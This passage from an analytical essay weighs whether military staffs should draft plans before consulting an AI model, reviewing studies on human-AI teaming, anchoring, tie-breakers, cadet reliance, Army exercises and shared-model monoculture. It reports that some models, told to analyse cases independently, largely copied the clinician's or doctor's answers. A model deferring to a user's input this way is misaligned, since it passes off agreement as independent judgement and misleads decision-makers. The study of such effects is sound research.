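| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
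| 90% | 99% |

At 48 percent the limit is lower than the people's own accuracy, because people who are wrong more often than right are even more likely to be wrong when they agree. The best tool in DASH-3, the Air Force trial, scored 97 percent. To justify overruling a tool that is right that often, two people would each need to be right about 85 percent of the time, and the planners there scored 48. (Drafting a plan isn't a yes-or-no question, which changes the calculation somewhat.)

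When the two people differ in skill, their odds are multiplied together instead of one person's odds being squared. A tired planner who is right 60 percent of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, and a rested specialist who is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Together they can usefully overrule an AI that is up to 93 percent accurate. Headquarters have few such specialists, but the procedure needs them only for disagreements. In Berger and colleagues' data, the weakest performers did 17 points better with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice.

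These limits are probably too generous, because people's errors aren't independent of the AI's. If they were, tie-breakers would have been right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Instead, they were right 71 percent of the time when the AI was right and 47 percent when it was wrong. Some cases are hard for everyone, and people also share errors with each other. If two people who are each 80 percent accurate always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing, and the limit on the AI would fall from 94 to 80 percent.

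In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people in every dataset, by about 2 to 10 points. But the AI alone beat the procedure in every dataset, even in predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people.

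*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found a similar pattern. The combination usually beat the person alone. It outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but often did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Planners who assume that a human edit can only improve a good draft may therefore be mistaken.

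### When the staff and the model know the same things

Suppose the planners have read in an intelligence summary that the enemy will probably attack from the south. The major has also given the summary to the model, whose draft puts the reserve in the south. A planner who treats the draft as new evidence of a southern attack has counted the summary twice.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) build a theory around this mistake in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. The person and the AI each hold pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The result depends on how far the person allows for the overlap and how much they trust the AI, where trust is the weight they give it relative to what a perfectly rational person would give.

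If the person handles both correctly, the team is at least as accurate as the person or the AI alone. If the person ignores the overlap, any of the three can be the most accurate. Suppose a person is right 76 percent of the time and fully trusts the AI. When half of the AI's evidence is already familiar to the person, Kong and colleagues' formulas imply that the team does best until the AI reaches about 82 percent accuracy, after which the AI does better alone. With 90 percent overlap, the team does best only if the AI's accuracy is between about 74 and 77 percent. Below that range, the person would do better alone, because the AI adds too little new information to make up for the double counting.

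Distrust can therefore be useful. If the person gives the AI half the proper weight, the AI does harm at 90 percent overlap only when its accuracy is below about 71 percent. But distrust also wastes a strong AI's advice. At 50 percent overlap, the AI alone would outperform the team once its accuracy reached 80 percent, compared with 82 percent if the person weighted it properly.

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then answered again after consulting one of two language models. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85 percent, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 80 percent, about the same as the 79 percent for that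 model alone.

The workers gave the models only 0.285 of the proper weight, so their main problem was distrust. Overlap was low, at 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's, based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the model's answer in 92 percent of disagreements, compared with 70 percent for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, apparently because workers could read the model's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, which the rule could not do.

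These workers changed their minds much more readily than the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, most of which used classifiers that produced a label or a probability. A language model produces reasons, which may make its advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. So the 34 percent figure may understate how readily a staff would adopt a model's suggestions.

Kong and colleagues caution that estimates from online workers may not carry over to high-stakes work. Overlap could be far higher in a headquarters, because everything the major gave the model came from the staff's own files, whereas the workers were answering questions from general knowledge. But a tired staff hasn't absorbed everything in its files. If the model's draft accounts for a fuel limit on page 14 that everyone has forgotten, the limit is in practice new information. The planners can reduce double counting by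 asking what each recommendation is based on. If the summary is the only reason to expect an attack from the south, the model's agreement shouldn't make them more confident.

### From single answers to whole plans

A staff can check an estimate of how long a march will take, or whether a bridge will hold, against what happens. A course of action is harder to judge because it has many parts, several different courses may work, and nobody learns how the rejected option would have gone.

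Averaging often makes no sense for a plan. If the staff wants the reserve in the north and the model puts it in the south, sending half to each place could be worse than either plan. But combining parts of both drafts, such as the model's artillery timings and the staff's northern reserve, can produce a better plan than either. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI working together may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. Berger and colleagues' procedure can't do this because it always selects one of two answers.

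The procedure would also need a tie-breaker every time, because two independently written plans always differ somewhere. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, tie-breakers answered the original question themselves, which here would mean writing a third plan. A tie-breaker who compared the two drafts instead would have to judge whether the model's work is sound, and the procedure's advantage came from not asking people to do that.

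A staff could avoid this by breaking the plan into narrower questions. One planner and the model could separately answer whether the bridge can carry tanks, and an engineer who has seen neither answer could settle any disagreement. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. A model split hard questions into parts, and people answered the parts on which it was least confident. This raised accuracy by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It made no difference to detecting deception, perhaps because the parts covered the topic of a conversation and not whether the speaker was being deceptive. Planners may likewise find that the method helps with fuel, distances and weights, which they can assess separately, but not with whether the whole plan will surprise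 the enemy.

The calculation for DASH-3 must also allow for both plans being viable. Suppose a staff's draft is viable 48 percent of the time and the tool's 97 percent, independently. Then both are viable 47 percent of the time, only the tool's is viable 50 percent of the time, and only the staff's is viable 1.4 percent of the time. A perfect judge of the two drafts would raise the share of viable plans from 97 to 98.4 percent. When only one draft was viable, a judge would have to pick it at least 97 percent of the time to do as well as always choosing the tool's draft.

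The case for an independent draft is much stronger when the staff and the tool perform about equally well. If the staff's drafts are viable 80 percent of the time and the tool's 85 percent, a perfect judge choosing between them would get a viable draft 97 percent of the time. A judge who picked correctly only 59 percent of the time would match the tool. An experienced staff working in its own field may be closer to this case than to DASH-3. These figures cover only viability, not the chance of beating the enemy.

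Accuracy also counts all errors equally, while a commander may care much more about some than others. Sending tanks onto a weak bridge is far worse than taking a longer route unnecessarily. The staff could therefore use a bridge only if the planner and the model independently judge it safe. If each would wrongly pass a weak bridge one time in five, both would do so one time in 25. But Berger and colleagues note that requiring unanimous approval also rejects more good options. If each would wrongly reject a sound bridge one time in five, the staff would reject a sound bridge 36 percent of the time.

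### Better on average and better tonight

Suppose judges could score plans from 0 to 100, and the model's drafts averaged 70 while the staff's averaged 60. Suppose also that both scores typically varied by about ten points from one mission to the next, independently of each other. The staff's draft would still be better on about 24 percent of missions.

How much the staff gains from having both drafts depends on how well someone chooses between them. A perfect judge would average 72, two points better than always using the model's draft. Choosing by coin toss would average 65. A judge who typically misjudges the gap between the drafts by 14 points would average 70.4, or 70.8 if they chose the staff's draft only when it looked at least ten points better. The gain is smaller if the same missions tend to be hard for both the staff and the model. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores,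 even a perfect judge would average only 70.8.

On these numbers, an independent staff draft adds little to average quality, and a plans cell with one night left might reasonably use the time for something else. But a ten-point improvement raises the average by the same amount whether the plan was good or terrible. If the staff's draft tends to be better on the missions where the model's plan would lose a brigade, it could be well worth the time.

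The available evidence on choosing between a person's answer and a model's is mostly discouraging. Xu and colleagues compared people with the language model GPT-5-mini on about 1,600 difficult questions, and the model was right far more often. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. A system that used both sides' confidence to choose between them scored 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the model alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to turn to a person.

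When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest, people's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy did not improve significantly on the questions the model got wrong.

People have more to offer where they are about as accurate as the model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people scored 62.5 percent and the model scored 65.3, but they tended to get different questions right. Always choosing the better of their two answers would have added more than ten points. Which was more accurate also depended on the subject. The model's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with people's errors and 0.60 with a second model's. A staff that wants a second opinion on a model's draft may therefore get more from a competent planner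 who hasn't read it than from another model.

Better confidence reports would help too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were each correct 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked whether they were correct. People were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided answers when they worked with advisers whose confidence tracked correctness better. A planning tool that reliably flagged its doubtful march times could be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that gave every estimate with equal confidence.

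But even a well-calibrated model can't flag a problem that depends on information it was never given. If the intelligence planner's doubt about the southern bridge came from a phone call with an engineer, it wasn't in the files that the major supplied. The staff's view deserves most of the weight on that point, even if the model's drafts are usually better, while the model's probably deserves more on missile ranges from a long spreadsheet. A staff can divide the weight this way only if the planner still raises the doubt after reading a finished draft, which is one reason it may matter whether the staff or the model goes first.

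## What do experiments show about who should go first?

Experiments give limited support for drafting first. In the closest test, doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis before writing their own did about as well as doctors who saw it afterwards, and both groups outscored doctors without the AI. But the doctors who wrote first also showed the AI their answers, and it tended to repeat them, so the trial didn't test an independent second opinion. None of the experiments tested both sequences with military staffs drafting whole plans. In exercises, some staffs have stuck with a model's bad plan and others have departed substantially from its advice. One Army brigade developed its courses of action by hand and used AI for other staff work, such as writing up orders.

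### Doctors who went first and second

The case for people judging before they see the AI's answer grew out of research on overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues argued in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people overrely on AI less often when something makes them think before accepting its answer. In Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022), readers of medical images anchored on the AI's finding when they saw it before making their own assessment. *First Impressions* (2026) also found the effect in shopping, where AI summaries of customer reviews moved people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

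A stronger pull towards the AI does harm only if the AI's answer is worse than the one the person would have reached without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), measured the quality of the final answers. They gave 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Twenty-seven doctors first saw an analysis by a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed, pasted them into the AI with the case, then kept or revised them. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where they came from.

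| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors first, then the AI | 82% |
| The AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues report a mean score of 87 percent and a median of 89.5 percent for the AI working alone. The 90 percent in the abstract appears to be the median rounded up. The mean is the right figure to compare with the doctors' means, but it comes from only 30 answers, and the AI's lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant.

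The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of doctors going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference reliably, but a large overall advantage for doctors going first looks unlikely in this setting.

The argument against a staff-first rule depends on people ending up close to where they start, and the scores also fit that argument. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the doctors alone. Doctors who wrote first closed a little over half of that gap, and doctors who saw the AI first closed about four fifths of it.

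The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on these (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. A military course of action is more like these decisions than like a list of evidence, so the result weighs against having staffs draft first. But it was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

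Among doctors who wrote their own answers first, the score for actionable decisions rose in 36 percent of cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 8 percent. One doctor who saw the AI's answer first still checked it, and noticed that it reported a fever when the patient's recorded temperature was only 99.6°F.

Writing first added about a minute to a case that took ten or eleven minutes. The increase was about a minute and a half without six doctors who didn't follow the instructions. Writing an independent draft would add much more time for a plans cell, because a course of action takes hours to write.

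### When the model anchors on the person

The order of work affected what information the AI had, as well as what the doctors had. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it often didn't. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group. When the doctor went first, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases. When the AI went first, without any doctor's answers, its analysis included all three diagnoses from a matched doctor in the other group in only 3 percent of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

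This makes the two orders hard to compare. Doctors who wrote first may have scored lower on actionable decisions because they clung to their own answers. They may also have received worse advice, because the AI had partly copied those answers. The trial had no third group that wrote first and then read an analysis from an AI that had seen only the case. Such a group could have separated these explanations, and it would also have tested the version of drafting first that would best suit a military staff.

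Newer models have the same tendency, though it is much weaker in some. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models at 21 settings on 61 published medical cases. Each model diagnosed a case alone and then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. The models' answers included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses 66 percent of the time before they saw the reasoning and 94 percent of the time afterwards.

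The effect on accuracy depended on the clinician's reasoning. After seeing an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because the expert's list contained it and they could repeat it. After seeing misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost none. When Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, all three recovered accuracy they had lost to bad input.

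If the midnight cell had shown the model its northern sketch and asked for a better plan, the model might well have kept the northern reserve in its draft. The planners could then have mistaken their own idea for independent support. They can avoid this with almost no extra work by opening a new session and giving the model the mission order, the intelligence summary and the unit list, but not the sketch. Once both drafts exist, they can ask the model to compare them.

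### What hundreds of other experiments add

The doctors did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone, which is the usual result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that sorted or predicted things rather than wrote. It expresses differences in standard deviations so that it can pool tests with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

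People working with an AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate on each of several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. They classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

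The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they created something, such as text or images, it did 0.19 better. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something, so the 0.19 gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Since drafting a course of action is a creative task and choosing one to recommend is a decision, a staff may gain more from working with a model on the draft than from asking it which option is best.

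The same team has since built a meta-analysis of generative AI experiments that AI agents update automatically. By late October 2026, it covered 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The broad pattern held for generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, they did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. That standard is slightly unfair, because picking the higher of two noisy scores after the event tends to overstate it. On creative tasks, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well.

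Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it. This is only a correlation, and the researchers' own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. But it suggests that having the staff and the model each draft the parts they do well may work better than having either one write the whole first draft.

When the model goes first, requiring planners to correct its draft can discourage them from looking for errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for performance made no consistent difference. A tired planner who would have to rewrite a faulty fuel plan has a similar reason not to look for faults.

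### What cadets did with wrong advice

Doctors and online workers may not behave like soldiers, whose training emphasises decisions under pressure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

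Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

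They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and infer that training against automation bias may do little to reduce algorithm aversion. These figures are probably too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so a figure of 44.4 percent would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The total of 516 rounds supports this, because it is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them.

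A firmer result is that cadets switched answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 percent). Civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets showed a simple form of calibrated reliance, which a headquarters could encourage by telling planners how a tool has performed on problems like theirs.

The experiment doesn't show that the cadets' training caused any of this. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. The experiment also doesn't show whether answering first helped, because everyone answered before seeing the advice.

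Identifying an aircraft is also very different from planning. In the easier rounds, participants had a guide to the right answer and could check the advice against the picture, but a planner looking at the reserve in the south has no such guide. Each cadet also answered alone and was given no reasons for the advice, whereas a staff works as a group and reads a draft that gives plausible reasons for its plan. The experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they would notice something the AI had left out, such as a refuelling stop.

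### Does it matter how good the first planner is?

A strong plans cell and a weak one may need different rules. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) explores this with a computer simulation of two planners, one standing for a person and one for an AI. Each makes a series of decisions that are either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). A planner's next decision is adequate if the weighted average of its recent decisions is at least 0.5. The simulated person gives more weight to the latest decisions, while the simulated AI weights all recent decisions equally.

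Suppose the last five decisions were 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 is adequate and 0 is inadequate. The AI weights them equally and gets an average of 0.6, so its next decision is adequate. The person gives them weights rising from 1 to 5 and gets an average of 0.4, so the person's next decision is inadequate. Runs of good or bad decisions therefore tend to continue, but the person changes course more easily. When the planners work in turn, the second one starts from some of the first one's decisions.

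Joint scores were highest when a person went first and did well, and the AI continued from there. Scores were lower when the AI went first, because the person who followed used only a small part of what it had produced. When the person went first and did badly, an AI that built on their decisions also did badly, scoring slightly worse than one that ignored those decisions and chose at random.

This is weak evidence about real staffs. Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that the main result follows closely from the rule they gave the AI. The joint score is also the average of the two planners' scores, so selecting the runs in which the person did well raises it even if the AI plans no better. The simulated AI also isn't generally the better planner, whereas the premise of the argument against a staff-first rule is that the model plans better than the staff.

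They also tested the idea on real data, predicting how share prices would react to 33,860 mergers and acquisitions. In one arrangement, an expert chose which facts about a deal to consider, and software then refined the formula. In the other, software searched every available variable, and a statistical filter, standing in for a human manager, discarded the weaker ones. Nine of the ten expert-first formulas predicted later deals better than the software-first formula, but only three comparisons were statistically significant. Every formula did worse than simply predicting the past average.

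The medical results from Lopez and colleagues are better evidence for the general idea, because real models improved after expert reasoning and usually got worse after misleading reasoning. A plans cell with a good grasp of the ground might therefore gain by giving the model its concept and asking for the details. A cell of inexperienced planners would probably do better to let the model start from the mission order, so that it doesn't build on their mistakes, but they may not know that their planning is weak.

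### What staffs have done in exercises

The clearest military example of anchoring comes from a game at the US Army War College in July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that had Donovan, a Scale AI tool running GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the players from using it at first, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as they were allowed to. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into play, yet one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

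Delaying access to the model evidently didn't protect this team. A delay only helps if planners use it to commit to a plan of their own, and it's unclear from the account whether this team did. The team had also found the fault by itself, so the remaining problem was getting everyone to act on it. A written draft might have helped by giving the team another plan to fall back on.

Two weeks earlier, students in an Army strategists' course had used a model to develop a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they hadn't simply adopted its answer. But the students didn't consider Taiwan, and the model didn't mention it, which the facilitator thought was an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both events anecdotal.

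Other students have been quick to doubt a model or have used it little. In the Small Wars Journal wargame described earlier, the staff at first assumed the model was wrong. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build an AI agent for a wargame at the Command and General Staff College, says in the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that the most valuable lesson was not to "ask one question and accept the first answer". In the Marine Corps exercises, Chapa and Cantu found that students often settled questions by asking one another instead of the model. They recommend set points at which planners must compare their own analysis with the model's, so planners would need to have done one by then.

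The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went further and kept AI out of drafting courses of action. In April 2026, it took its AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, for an exercise against a live opposing force. Three of its staff officers describe the method for the Modern War Institute. The plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand, at a map with the commander and the operations officer. He then talked through the chosen plan for 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and within 30 minutes an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format.

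The brigade produced three full orders this way, each in about 23 hours. It also used AI to pull tasks, limits and deadlines out of the division's order, and sent its battalions a warning order (early notice of a mission) within an hour. Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, put this at under half an hour in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He said the time saved let the staff do more wargaming.

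The executive officer also had an AI tool write awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Questions can steer a staff's attention, but they don't offer a finished plan to anchor on. The midnight cell could have used the model this way and kept both of its sketches.

The tools made serious mistakes. Section chiefs found wrong unit names, phase lines in reversed order, invented names for control measures (the lines and points that coordinate units on a map) and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The three officers credit training and discipline for catching these errors, though nobody knows how many the section chiefs missed. It probably also helped that the staff had made the plan itself, since people who have just drawn phase lines on a map can easily see that an order has reversed them.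 If the model had invented the plan, they would have had less to check the order against.

Bell and the three officers give different reasons for drafting by hand. Bell says language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are poor at developing courses of action. A better model could make that claim false. The officers argue that developing courses of action depends on tactical imagination, a feel for the ground and the commander's sense of acceptable risk, and that AI should support the staff's work without replacing the commander's judgment. They would still hold much of this view if the model's drafts were better.

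The officers call AI's limited role in drafting the most important finding of the exercise, but they chose that role, and the exercise didn't test it. The plans officer never asked the model for a course of action, and their account doesn't compare the brigade with a similar one that planned without AI or let a model draft. The brigade's results are therefore equally consistent with DASH-3, in which an AI tool outplanned people, and with Bell's view that models plan badly. Another brigade could test a model's drafting at its next rotation. An officer with no part in the planning would give the model the division's order and keep its courses of action sealed until the staff had finished its own. Observers could then score both sets without knowing who wrote them, and the commander could say whether the model's options would have changed the plan.

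## Would shared drafts make many plans fail together?

A model can improve the plan at every headquarters and still make a disaster for the whole force more likely, because headquarters that share a model may also share its mistakes. This is the risk of algorithmic monoculture. Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. But staffs from the same schools share mistakes too, and nobody has measured whether plans they write themselves fail together less often than plans that start from a model's draft. Within one headquarters, a staff may get much of the benefit of variety by writing one of the options itself.

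### Ten headquarters and one model

Suppose ten headquarters plan attacks for the same day. If each staff writes its own plan, each plan has a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. On average three plans fail, and six or more fail about 4.7 percent of the time. If all ten staffs use the same model, each plan has a 10 percent chance of failing, but the plans share every flaw, so they all succeed or all fail. On average one plan fails, but all ten fail 10 percent of the time.

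Each commander is right to prefer the model, which cuts the risk of failure from 30 to 10 percent. The danger arises only at corps level, where the commander can use reserves to cover for three failed attacks but probably not for ten.

In practice, plans would share only some flaws. The third row below shows the case where half of the model's failures come from a flaw that makes all ten plans fail, and the rest are independent. Staffs can also share flaws, so the last row shows the case where a third of their failures have a common cause.

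| Who plans | Average number of failures | Chance that six or more fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffs, no shared flaws | 3 | 4.7% | under 0.001% |
| Model, all flaws shared | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Model, half of failures shared | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Staffs, a third of failures shared | 3 | 11% | 10% |

How much this matters depends on how bad it is for plans to fail together. Suppose the whole front gives way on any day when six or more attacks fail, causing extra harm beyond the failed attacks themselves. If the model's plans share every flaw, independent staff plans are the better choice only if that extra harm is more than about 38 times the harm from one failed attack. If the model's plans share half of their failures, the extra harm must be more than about 750 times as great as that from one failed attack. Losing a war could be that bad, but losing a day's ground usually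 isn't.

It is also an extreme case for ten plans to all succeed or fail together. Each headquarters gives the model different orders and terrain. If the model overestimates how fast tanks can cross mud, only the plans that rely on crossing mud will suffer, unless an enemy finds a way to trigger the flaw in every plan. If the first attack fails on Monday, headquarters that attack on Tuesday can correct their plans first. A shared flaw may also be easier to find and fix than ten separate ones.

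Headquarters that share a model can also all lose it at once. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), the US military used Anthropic's tools to plan its January raid into Venezuela. The Pentagon later declared the company's products a supply-chain risk and began replacing them while units were still using them.

The theory of monoculture comes mostly from hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a better shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hires even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms take turns in random order, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Under fairly mild conditions, some algorithms are good enough that both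 firms will choose them, although the firms would hire better people overall by ranking independently. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, but if it had made its own list, its first choice would often still be available and would be better on average.

Two brigades that need separate crossing sites on one river are in a similar position if a model ranks the sites identically for both. The comparison is loose because a division would normally assign the sites. If the shared algorithm were accurate enough, it would also produce better combined results than independent rankings.

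Later research gives less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Raghavan returned to the question with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, partly because firms could average many independent rankings into one shared ranking. In their simulations, this produced better hires than separate rankings did. Although averaging improves typical quality, ten headquarters that all act on the averaged answer would still share its remaining errors.

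Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of exploration more seriously. They simulated people choosing between two options of unknown quality, each picking whatever had worked best so far. People who all shared the same information more often failed to identify the better option than people who learned in separate groups. An army whose headquarters all follow similar drafts might likewise never discover that another way of crossing a river works better.

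### Three options for one commander

Inside one headquarters, the commander carries out only one plan, so the best option matters more than the average. If judges score plans from 0 to 100 as before, and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three options scores on average

*mean + 0.846 × spread × √(1 − correlation)*

where the spread is the standard deviation. Three options from one model, with a mean of 70, a spread of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, have an expected best of about 73.8. Three independent staff options, with a mean of 65 and a spread of 12, have an expected best of about 75.2. The staff's options are worse on average, but they differ more, so the best one is further above the rest.

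As with a choice between two drafts, the staff gets this benefit only if somebody recognises the best option. A random choice from the staff's set averages 65, compared with 70 from the model's. But the judge doesn't have to be especially good, because on these numbers the staff's set stays ahead until the judge typically misjudges each option by about 16 points. Judging plans is hard. When four qualified planners checked model-written briefs against specific requirements for *MA-Bench*, the planning benchmark, they split two against two on 26 of 190 verdicts.

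The independence of the staff's options is more doubtful. The same few people write all of them, often on the same night, and a correlation of 0.25 between the options is enough to remove the staff's advantage. A staff that writes one serious option and two throwaways, as Brender says staffs often do, has only one real option.

A mixed set of two options from the model and one independent option from the staff does better than either, with an expected best of about 75.6, and the staff has to write only one draft. The midnight cell could have assembled such a set by finishing its northern option and briefing it alongside the model's.

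### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A force that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

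These figures may overstate the problem. If the answer key contains errors, accurate models will agree on right answers that are marked wrong. The 60 percent also covers only cases in which both models failed, and the risk to ten headquarters depends on how often that happens. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives a rough idea for the hardest questions. All 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, so consulting another of those models would not have helped on those 160.

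Two studies found similarities in how different models make decisions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. *The Prompt War* (2025) asked models whether to intervene militarily in invented crises. On average, some favoured intervention much more than others, but they mostly gave heavy weight to the same factors, especially public support and the chance of victory. The same wrong estimate of the chance of victory could therefore mislead both a cautious model and a less cautious one.

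*MA-Bench* is closer to staff work. It gave 20 models the documents for ten fictional crises and checked their mission analyses against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. When models failed to include something required, they left it out entirely about 60 percent of the time. Every model did better on facts stated in the documents (a pooled pass rate of 58 percent) than on judgements it had to infer (33 percent).

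The models are weak in the same areas, but they may not miss the same things. One brief by Claude Opus 5 cited a paragraph three times without naming the seven partner governments listed there. Another brief by the same model, on the same crisis, named all seven. Some omissions are therefore due to chance, and a staff can catch them by asking for a second brief. The paper doesn't report how often two models miss the same requirement, but anyone could calculate this from the benchmark's released data.

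The evidence is more contested for open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer the same questions 50 times and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 on 79 percent of questions. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

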